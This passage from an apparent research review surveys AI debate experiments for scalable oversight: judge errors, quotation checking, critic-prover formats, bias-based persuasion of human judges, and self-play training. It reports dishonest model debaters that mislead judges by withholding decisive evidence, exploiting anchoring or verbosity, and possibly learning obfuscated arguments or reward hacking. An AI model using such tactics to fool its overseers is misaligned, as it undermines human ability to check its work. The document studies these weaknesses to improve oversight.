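| Judge missed an argument or key evidence in the debate | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible (three fixed rounds) |
| Right answer hard to show with quotations | Not recorded | 26% |
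| Right answer only implied by the story | 4% | 14% |

The most common problem in both experiments was critic failure. Khan and colleagues report that the honest debater often failed to quote a passage in the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. In other debates, it spent its later turns repeating passages the judge had already seen. The debaters could read the whole story, so finding a better passage would have taken no special ability and little extra effort.

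Judge failure came next, and it includes cases where the judge stopped after one round, even though the honest debater may not yet have pointed out the flaw. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and whenever the judge changes sides.

The researchers assigned these labels in hindsight, knowing which answer was right and that the debate had been lost, which makes a missing quotation easier to notice. Some of the passages may have been harder to pick out during the debate than the percentages suggest. Nobody reported a similar analysis of the model judge's errors, which were twice as common as the human judges' errors.

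### What checking quotations can and cannot fix

If nobody checks quotations, a debater can invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge without the text cannot tell. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. Judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote. They were most accurate when debaters could only quote, which fits the 2022 finding that extracts helped people but arguments did not. Free argument seems to have helped the dishonest side more than the honest side in these experiments.

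Checking quotations does not always work, even against invented passages. Model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

Checking that quotations are genuine also doesn't reveal what a speaker has left out. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, 74% of the human judges' errors involved a dishonest consultant who quoted genuine passages but withheld the decisive ones. Judges asked for contrary evidence but usually didn't get it, and they couldn't tell whether the consultant was withholding it or none existed. An opponent with the same text can quote the missing passage, which is probably the clearest benefit of debate in these studies.

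An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 suggests that a small amount of checking can even make a judge worse. The author had a model write descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, then ran three debates on each question between copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly weak model by 2026 standards. The judge could not read the descriptions but could check a claim by asking another model whether the text supported it. When the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B, the wrong side won 1.9% of debates with no checks, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With 20 checks, tested on a smaller set of 39 debates, the wrong side won none. A smaller judge model also did worse with one, two or five checks than with none.

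The author read the debates that judges decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the model answering its questions had rejected a claim by the honest side that was true or nearly true. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the party had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the model simply answered no. In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then trusted that side's conclusion.

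The first problem is mostly a fault in the checking tool, but judges could make the second mistake even with a perfect tool. Another weakness of the experiment is that the author reported no score for judges who saw only the two answers. The right answers may have been easy to guess, which would help explain the very low error rate without any checks. Still, the results show how a judge can mistake confirmation of one detail for support for the whole argument.

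A critic can also make judges check claims less often. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, two of the five model pairings gained nothing from debate. In those two, the judge's rate of checking claims fell by tens of percentage points after the critic spoke.

### Why these debates say little about obfuscation

Michael and colleagues wrote that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. Their error analysis supports this, but the design of the debates would have made such arguments very unlikely anyway.

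The honest debater had only a short text to search. A person can reread a 5,000-word story in about half an hour, and a model can have all of it available at every turn. When a debater says something false about the story's events, the opponent can usually find a passage that contradicts it. In the human debates, judges reached the right answer 84% of the time, even though the two sides together revealed on average only 3.5% of the story, or fewer than 1,000 characters.

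Both debaters can check the source text for what a spy did with an invoice, but they have no such way to look up the factors of RSA-2048. The dishonest debater usually knows which passages damage its case and avoids them, so at least one side knows about the flaw. Khan and colleagues' debaters also had little room for a long chain of steps, because each had at most 450 words for the entire debate.

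The choice of questions made obfuscation even less likely. Both teams used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. This gave them a reliable answer key, but it also excluded the questions on which an informed person might not find the flaw in a tempting argument.

Some questions require more than a single passage. Parrish and colleagues reviewed a sample of their debates and found that the dishonest writer was at a strong disadvantage when one answer was plainly true and the other plainly false. When a question asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the arguments for the two answers were about equally convincing.

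Even a factual question can depend on the whole text. In one story, an alien ship captures some people and wants to deliver them unharmed. The wrong answer was that the ship was taking them to bounty hunters, and its defender argued that bounty hunters typically want captives unharmed. The honest writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, because it is a claim about every page, but one line could disprove it if it were false. A judge can therefore treat the opponent's failure to produce that line as good evidence, as long as the opponent has read the story and wants to win.

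Interpretive questions are harder, because there may be no single line that settles them. An honest debater may have to describe a pattern that runs through the story, and a judge who sees only a few hundred words of it has to trust the description. Khan and colleagues found that, of the debates the honest debater lost before human judges, 26% involved an answer that was hard to show with quotations and 14% involved one that the story only implied. Since the wrong side won 12% of debates, these cases make up at most about 5% of all debates, and fewer if the two groups overlap. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, yet just 4% of the debates their honest debaters lost, apparently a single debate, involved an implied answer.

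These cases resemble obfuscation because the honest debater may be right but unable to show it. However, the honest debater usually knows what is wrong with the other reading and lacks the space or the quotations to demonstrate it. Parrish and colleagues also thought that both answers to some interpretive questions could be correct, with one better or more complete than the other. In such a debate, the weaker answer may have no fatal flaw for the opponent to find.

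Michael and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, so the judges may have succeeded partly because the lying was weak. The study also did not test expert intuition that has no short justification. A debate about that kind of knowledge would come closer to the conditions in which Barnes and Christiano found obfuscation than a debate about a short story in which a few lines settle the question.

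Researchers were still using hidden stories in 2025, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a criticism that Kenton and colleagues made in 2024, that hidden text and verified quotations limit how fully an experiment can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. In these experiments, an honest debater can win by showing the judge a passage the judge has never seen, without having to find a mistake in reasoning that the judge can already read in full.

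## Debates in which the judge can see the whole problem

When the judge can see the whole problem, the debaters' only advantage is that they are more capable. This was also true in the 2020 physics debates where Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments.

### The 2024 comparison across nine kinds of question

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, using 128 from each. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, as in the QuALITY experiments. In five others, the judge could see everything the debaters could. These five covered school maths problems (with short Python programs as the candidate answers), logic puzzles, general knowledge, difficult science, and questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods. The ninth set combined text with images.

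The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study. They argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, each judge also ruled after consultancy and chose between the two answers without help.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, with or without a hidden article. The comparison with judges who answered alone was less flattering:

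| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so it had no disadvantage for the debate to overcome. The two judges between them in strength got a small benefit from debate or none. All four models are far behind current ones, so the exact results are mostly of historical interest.

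The team also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong, all from datasets in which the judge could see the whole problem. Twelve were logic puzzles. In 11 of those the judge made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater argued poorly. The honest debater had often identified the flaw, but the judge didn't use that information. These flaws were easy to find, because the experimenters had made each wrong answer by swapping "is" with "is not" in a correct chain of reasoning. A debater only had to compare a few short statements with the facts in the puzzle.

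The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, the set about common falsehoods, and had more varied causes. In six, the dishonest debater interpreted an ambiguous question in a way that favored the wrong answer. The judge was inattentive in two and made a logical error in one. The honest debater argued weakly in two, and one depended on outside information that the judge could not verify. The team did not report any case among the 24 in which the honest debater searched for a flaw and failed to find it.

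*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also suggests that the outcome depends on the judge's ability. In its TruthfulQA debates, judges with more general ability reached the right answer more often, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge.

### What debate should have to beat

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A large improvement over judges who answered alone would have been much stronger evidence for debate, but they did not find one.

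In a forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, one commenter suggested a tougher consultant that would write eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge found most convincing. If most of the submitted arguments were for the right answer, selecting for persuasiveness would favour the truth even without an opponent.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy. But that model has normally chosen its answer rather than been assigned one, so a fairer baseline is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whatever it thinks is right.

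Kenton and colleagues also tested judges who could see the whole problem. The consultant chose the correct answer 84% of the time, and judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting the consultant's mistakes but somewhat worse at accepting its correct answers. These effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge, but the opponent made weaker judges less accurate overall.

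But overall accuracy may be the wrong measure if the verdicts will be used to train a model. Accepting a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning, which is worse than failing to reward a right answer.

Similar doubts apply to other ways of helping people supervise models. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show a benefit from one simple method. They compared the method with a strategy in which evaluators answer the question themselves if they know the answer. Recchia also co-wrote a paper on debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue more broadly that experiments designed around debate do not generalise to other methods of supervision.

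*NYU debate training update* reports that better debaters made judges more accurate in its preliminary experiments, but the same pattern appeared in comparison conditions that lacked the distinctive features of debate. Such findings therefore need to be compared with a baseline.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared each judge's answers before and after reading a debate. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, with no hidden text. GPT-5.2 was wrong about 15% of the time before reading the debates and 10% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at about 15% but rose to 21%, although that change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Tests with newer models therefore have not settled whether debate helps judges, and the effect can depend on which model is judging.

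### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tests a form of debate in which no model is assigned a wrong answer. One copy of the stronger model, the prover, writes a solution. A second copy, the critic, decides whether the solution is correct and argues for that view. The weaker judge then accepts or rejects the solution. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the prover defends its solution without a critic.

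The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. A program can score both kinds of answer by running hidden tests on the code or by comparing the grid with the correct one.

The study's main measure is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the share of those verdicts that were right) and R is recall (the share of answers deserving that verdict that received it). Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

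Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In one of these three, the gain fell to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Debate had no measurable benefit in the other two pairings, which the researchers interpreted as ruling out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points.

The study's error counts help explain why wrong answers still won. Every figure in this table is a percentage of all answers, right and wrong. Debate helped in the first three rows.

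| Stronger model and judge | Task | Wrong answers | Wrong and accepted, consultancy | Wrong and accepted, debate | Wrong but endorsed by critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 26.4% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.5% | 18.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 39.5% | 27.7% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 32.4% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 17.3% |
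| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 34.9% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 13.0% |

Even where debate helped, the false acceptance rate remained high. Judges accepted 22% of the wrong answers in the Gemini debates, 33% in the larger Qwen pairing and 47% in the Opus debates. In each case, the judge accepted about as many wrong answers as the critic endorsed. These judges followed their critics closely, so the critic had probably found nothing wrong with most of the wrong answers that the judge accepted.

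Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the prover and critic. Macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, but after debate it stayed at about 0.84. If the old judge had been ignoring many good objections, a better one would have raised the score after debate. But the new judge may have missed the same flaws as the critic, so the result does not show that the remaining flaws were hard to find.

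The same experiment matters for the dispute over baselines because it cut debate's advantage from 14 points to 3. With the simpler prompt as well, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The original prompt told judges to distrust the prover's defence and construct their own counterexamples, which sometimes led them to invent bugs. In one debate, both debaters correctly described a working program. The judge rejected it anyway, claiming that it would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevents that. Some of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that made judges worse when they had no critic.

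Extra computation does not seem to explain the rest. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap for the larger Qwen pairing, and it made the smaller Qwen judge worse. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, removing the later speeches changed only 1% to 6% of the verdicts.

A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' own summary, objected that F1 can make one random guesser look better than another. Macro-F1 has the same problem. If half the answers are right, a judge that says "correct" at random half the time scores 0.50, while one that says it 90% of the time scores about 0.40. The objection doesn't undermine the result here, because the raw error rate fell from 19.5% to 12.1% for the larger Qwen pairing, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Opus.

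### When the critic is no better than the judge

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helps only if two conditions hold. One is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees the answer without arguments.

Debate can fail to help the judge even when models check solutions more accurately than they solve problems. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and were right 76% to 91% of the time when checking a solution. All five pairings had this advantage, but two gained nothing from debate. In those two, the critic's macro-F1 was about the same as that of the judge working alone, so following the critic would not have helped the judge on average.

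A pilot debate on olympiad maths, which the researchers left out of their main results, shows how a critic can miss an error. In a problem about 25 students and some candy, the prover read one phrase as allowing any division of the students into groups, added the numbers from 0 to 24, and answered 300, which was not the official answer. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and called the derivation sound, but did not check whether the prover had read the phrase correctly. Even a perfectly careful judge who relied on this critic would have accepted the wrong answer.

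Critics also attacked correct answers. While tracing one program by hand, a critic skipped a line that lowers a counter after each pass and concluded that the program gave the wrong result. When the prover pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics wrongly rejected 3% to 11% of all answers on the programming problems but less than 2% on the puzzles. The researchers suggest that a mistaken trace looks more plausible than a mistaken rule, which anyone can check against several worked examples.

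### When the judge does not check what the critic says

The second condition is that the judge has to check the critic's claim instead of just repeating it. In one successful debate, the prover's program had to build a tree, a branching network without loops, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. It also had to reject totals too small for any tree, but the prover had set the limit too low. A judge without a critic retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic gave the true minimum. The judge derived it again, then tried a case that neither debater had run, a tree of three nodes with a total of 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

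The judge gpt-oss-20B did much worse with an equally simple objection. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. In its last speech, the critic named this input and gave the right answer, but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge then wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for an input of 0, though the program has no such rule. It dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence in its verdict. The failure was clearly the judge's, because the critic had said where the flaw was and the judge needed to follow only three lines of code to confirm it.

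To see how often judges checked claims themselves, the researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of its verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The other three judges checked claims at least 78% of the time in every format. No person verified Claude Opus's labels, so the large drops are more reliable than the exact percentages.

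With only five pairings, the experiment cannot show that each condition matters separately. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited and neither held in the other two, so no pairing combined a clearly better critic with a judge that didn't check. The three that benefited were also the most capable, and the researchers acknowledge that some other difference in ability could explain part of the result.

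### Why a missed flaw is not yet an obfuscated one

The first condition depends only on how often the critic is right, so a critic that overlooks an obvious bug gets the same score as one that searches thoroughly and misses a flaw no comparable model could find. The second condition matters only once the critic has a criticism to make. Whether a pairing meets these conditions therefore doesn't show whether any of its wrong answers were obfuscated.

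It seems that critics and judges could have found some of the flaws they missed. Claude Opus reviewed cases in which a critic endorsed a wrong answer. In 85% to 100% of them, the critic had accepted the prover's framing of the problem and checked the answer only against that framing. Judges made the same mistake. In one puzzle, a consultant said that the output grid consisted of four copies of the input, some of them mirrored. The judge confirmed this for the cells the consultant had discussed and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells. The judge could have discovered that the rule was false by comparing it with the third worked example.

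These errors also had many visible effects. The tree program failed six of its ten hidden tests, so a critic who could run it on a few varied inputs would very likely have seen it fail. Barnes and Christiano worried about arguments in which a search that small would almost certainly find nothing. However, a few transcripts can't show that every missed flaw was this easy to find, and the experiment did not measure how much more effort the critics would have needed to find the flaws they missed.

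The format also differs from the 2020 debates because the prover was trying to solve the problem and nobody told the critic when the solution was wrong. These debates therefore do not meet the 2020 definition of obfuscation. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* called the format a "scaffolded grader", meaning more an aid to marking answers than a contest, and the person who replied agreed that it was not adversarial. The debaters had also not trained against the judge, so they had no chance to learn which flaws it tends to miss.

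*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* says the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to its experiments, because that concern assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. This description is odd, since people first encountered the problem in debates with many rounds, but the conclusion is right.

Faulty answer keys also make it harder to identify obfuscated arguments in benchmark debates. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, the same group found that judges accepted 90% of programs labeled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this result to problems with the tasks. An automated review found such problems in 57% of them, including ambiguous instructions and tests that reject correct programs. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first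 and last day. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten dates for January 1 to January 10, and the judge accepted them, but the test accepted only nine. Such cases have to be excluded before looking for obfuscated arguments, because a critic will also fail to find a flaw when there isn't one.

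## Human judges swayed by presentation and prior belief

People also accept wrong answers when the evidence against those answers is on the page. An error rate supports a claim of obfuscation only if it is higher than the rate in these cases, because a rate no higher than that can be explained without hidden flaws.

### Detective stories told in different styles

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used language models to write 68 debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found especially suspicious. Each side retold the facts that suited it, made its accusation and answered the other side. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and picked a suspect. Those who picked the culprit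 earned a small bonus.

Four of the debates were plain, but in the other 64, one side used a technique aimed at one of four known weaknesses in human judgment: anchoring (people give too much weight to what they hear first), verbosity bias (they mistake length for quality), fallacy oversight (they miss bad logic) or pro-jargon bias (they trust technical language). The side accusing the culprit used the technique in half of these 64 debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half.

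On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. No individual technique had a statistically significant effect, and the study was too small to show whether one worked better than another.

Six language models judged every debate first, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if it changed at least one model's verdict in favour of the side using the technique and none against it. They rewrote the rest. An average attempt at persuasion would probably have a smaller effect on people. But a debater trained to win approval would also keep whatever works, so the selected debates may be a better guide to what training could produce.

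The first speaker won 70.8% of the verdicts in the plain debates, 66.9% when the first speaker used a technique, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. On these figures, the techniques helped only the second speaker, which is odd. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so chance may explain part of the first speaker's lead in them. The 8.6 points don't depend on the plain debates, because they are half the gap between 66.9% and 49.7%.

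Manipulation was also not the main reason people got these cases wrong, since they named the culprit only about 51% of the time in the plain debates, no better than chance. In the debates about hidden stories described earlier, human judges were right 84% to 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that speaking order had a large effect, with 63% accuracy when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, each story kept the same speaking order in all its debates, so this compares one pair of stories with another, and one pair may have been harder.

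Some of the errors were clearly the judges' fault. In one story about a stolen diamond necklace, the decisive clue is the marks that the thief's pointed heels left in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Among the judges who explained their verdict, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. One judge had seen the clue but found the pockets more convincing, writing that they gave the colonel a better opportunity "than the indentations in the carpet".

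Other errors are harder to classify. One participant wrote that there wasn't enough evidence against either suspect, went with a gut feeling and chose wrongly. When a change of style alone changes a verdict, the judge has responded to something besides the evidence, but may have sided with the better-sounding debater because the evidence didn't settle the case. An obfuscated argument would also leave a judge without enough evidence to decide, so these people might do just as badly against a flaw that nobody could find. The detective debates didn't test this, because the debater accusing the real culprit always worked from reasons that the researchers had prepared using the solution.

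Some of the debates also differed in more than style, since the longer versions contained an extra reason with supporting facts. The opponent's speeches were unchanged from the plain debate, so nobody objected to a fallacy or asked what jargon meant. A live critic might have reduced the effect.

Noticing the technique did not make people more accurate. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used it. Those who could chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Distrusting the manipulative speakers did not help overall because half of them were right.

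### Judges who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports better results, from 507 human judgments across five formats. Participants first said what they believed about a technology in general, such as whether anyone had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a short debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported research into them. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other debater, which had not yet seen that argument, claimed that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

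In the main debate condition, 92 people judged the same pair of statements before and after the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy did not change meaningfully (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

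Because the debate group started below 50%, guessing again would also have raised its score. But guessing would not explain why about 35% of the people who began with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one. Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain, because the two groups' final scores differed by only nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups this small.

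Even after a debate, 42% of these judges chose the wrong statement. Their general beliefs made a large difference. Those who started with a correct general belief were right 70% of the time after the debate. Those who started with a mistaken one improved more, but only from 20% to 44%.

Such an error counts as a judge failure if the honest debater stated the flaw, but it is often understandable. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so someone who had never heard of Concorde had only the two models' conflicting claims to go on. The carpet marks in the detective story were easier to judge, because the judge only had to weigh two clues.

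Judges' confidence was a partial guide to whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. But in the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so a developer could not just discard hesitant verdicts and trust the rest.

Model judges benefited less consistently. The researchers tested them once with no assigned belief and once with instructions that gave them a general belief that was correct in half the trials. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the debate.

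| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% (significant) | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% (significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% (significant) |

Some models' accuracy changed much more than the averages suggest. Among judges assigned a mistaken belief, debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so the scores may partly reflect how each model balanced those two instructions. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% with no assigned belief, so the instructions can't explain its drop.

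### Research that confirms a wrong answer

A judge with no initial opinion can acquire one by reading the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate and then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right most of the time. They spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online before giving a final estimate. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check.

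The research questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all its answers would have scored slightly higher than either group's average.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But in their written explanations, participants often counted finding nothing against an answer as a point in its favour. One participant, whose research on a legal question had settled little, reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

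Failing to find a flaw is good evidence that there is none only if the search would probably have found one, as with spot checks on a long argument. Here, specialists reviewed GPT-4's research questions for the 12 answers it got wrong. They thought that for each answer at least one question would point a non-expert towards the right answer, but that only 39% of the questions overall would do so, and that many would have taken a long time to research.

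No opponent showed participants the contrary evidence, which was somewhere on the internet, so these errors are not clear cases of judges failing. In an earlier experiment by the same team, which was slightly closer to debate, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read a model-written argument for each answer. That half was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Seeing both sides may have helped slightly, but it gave people no advantage over accepting the model's answers.

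### Voting and discussion as remedies

Several judges should do better than one if they make different mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this by sorting the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

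Most of this rise came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three conditions that supplied the verdicts, individual judges were already right 54% to 63% of the time after reading a debate. If each judge has a 59% chance of being right, roughly the average here, and the judges' errors are independent, a majority of three should be right about 63% of the time. The result fits that prediction, but 72 groups are too few to rule out that judges tended to be wrong on the same debates.

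Voting also did little to correct errors that judges shared. When most members of a group started with a mistaken general belief, the majority was right only 42% of the time after the debate, compared with 83% for other groups. Combining verdicts helped much more in Khan and colleagues' study, but their individual judges were already right 88% of the time.

Discussing the debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person instead deliberated with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not statistically significant.

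Among copies of the same model, discussion tended to favour the wrong side. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies correct general beliefs and others mistaken ones. A judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up right answers 17% of the time and wrong ones 9% of the time. Requiring the three-judge panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The judges with mistaken beliefs may have followed their instructions more rigidly, so the wrong answers were not necessarily more persuasive.

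Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. The researchers drew judges from five models and gave them different personal backgrounds. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The models and backgrounds changed together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Every panel had read a debater arguing for the right answer, so a judge who had followed that argument could repeat it to the others. No panel was tested on a flaw that that debater couldn't find.

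## Training debaters against a weaker judge

In most of the debates described so far, models argued with whatever skill they already had. Irving and his co-authors instead proposed rewarding models for winning, so that they would improve by practising against each other. A model trained this way might learn to find and explain its opponent's mistakes, but it might also learn to write arguments with flaws that are harder to find, or to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

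### The first gain from training

Researchers at New York University reported a gain from this kind of training in 2024, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model, arguing about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training favored the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side, without giving the model the correct answer.

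The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before retraining, it agreed too readily with consultants (72% of the time), the same weakness that Michael, one of the researchers, had pointed out in Khan and colleagues' judge. The team therefore first trained the judge on verdicts people gave in earlier experiments.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated old transcripts. Over the debater's training, the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points. Consultants also became more persuasive, with their win rate rising from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate when judging them.

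The researchers then changed what the judge read to test where debate's advantage came from. The figures are averages over training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's speeches | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

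Most of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing both sides. Letting the debaters reply to each other added at most about two points, and the judge did just as well with one-round debates in which neither side could reply. The debaters often accused each other of misreading the story, but these accusations had little visible effect on the verdicts.

Instead, the debaters learned to show more evidence. By the end of training, they quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. In contrast, 98% of what consultants quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. The debaters' skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against, while the consultants' skills transferred much less well.

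This is a good sign, but the researchers did not rule out that stronger models would learn to use obfuscated arguments. Debates about hidden stories give debaters little opportunity to use such arguments.

### Google DeepMind's experiment with competition maths

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is closer to the setting that matters for obfuscation, because the judge could see the whole problem. A Google DeepMind team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

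The same model played both sides, writing solutions as the prover and attacking them as the critic. It could reason before writing, but the judge and the opponent saw only the finished text. The judge ruled eight times on each exchange. The prover's reward was the share of rulings in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight rulings favoured the prover, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

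For comparison, the team trained one prover without a critic and another with rewards based on the answer key. In the other runs, they used the key only for measurement.

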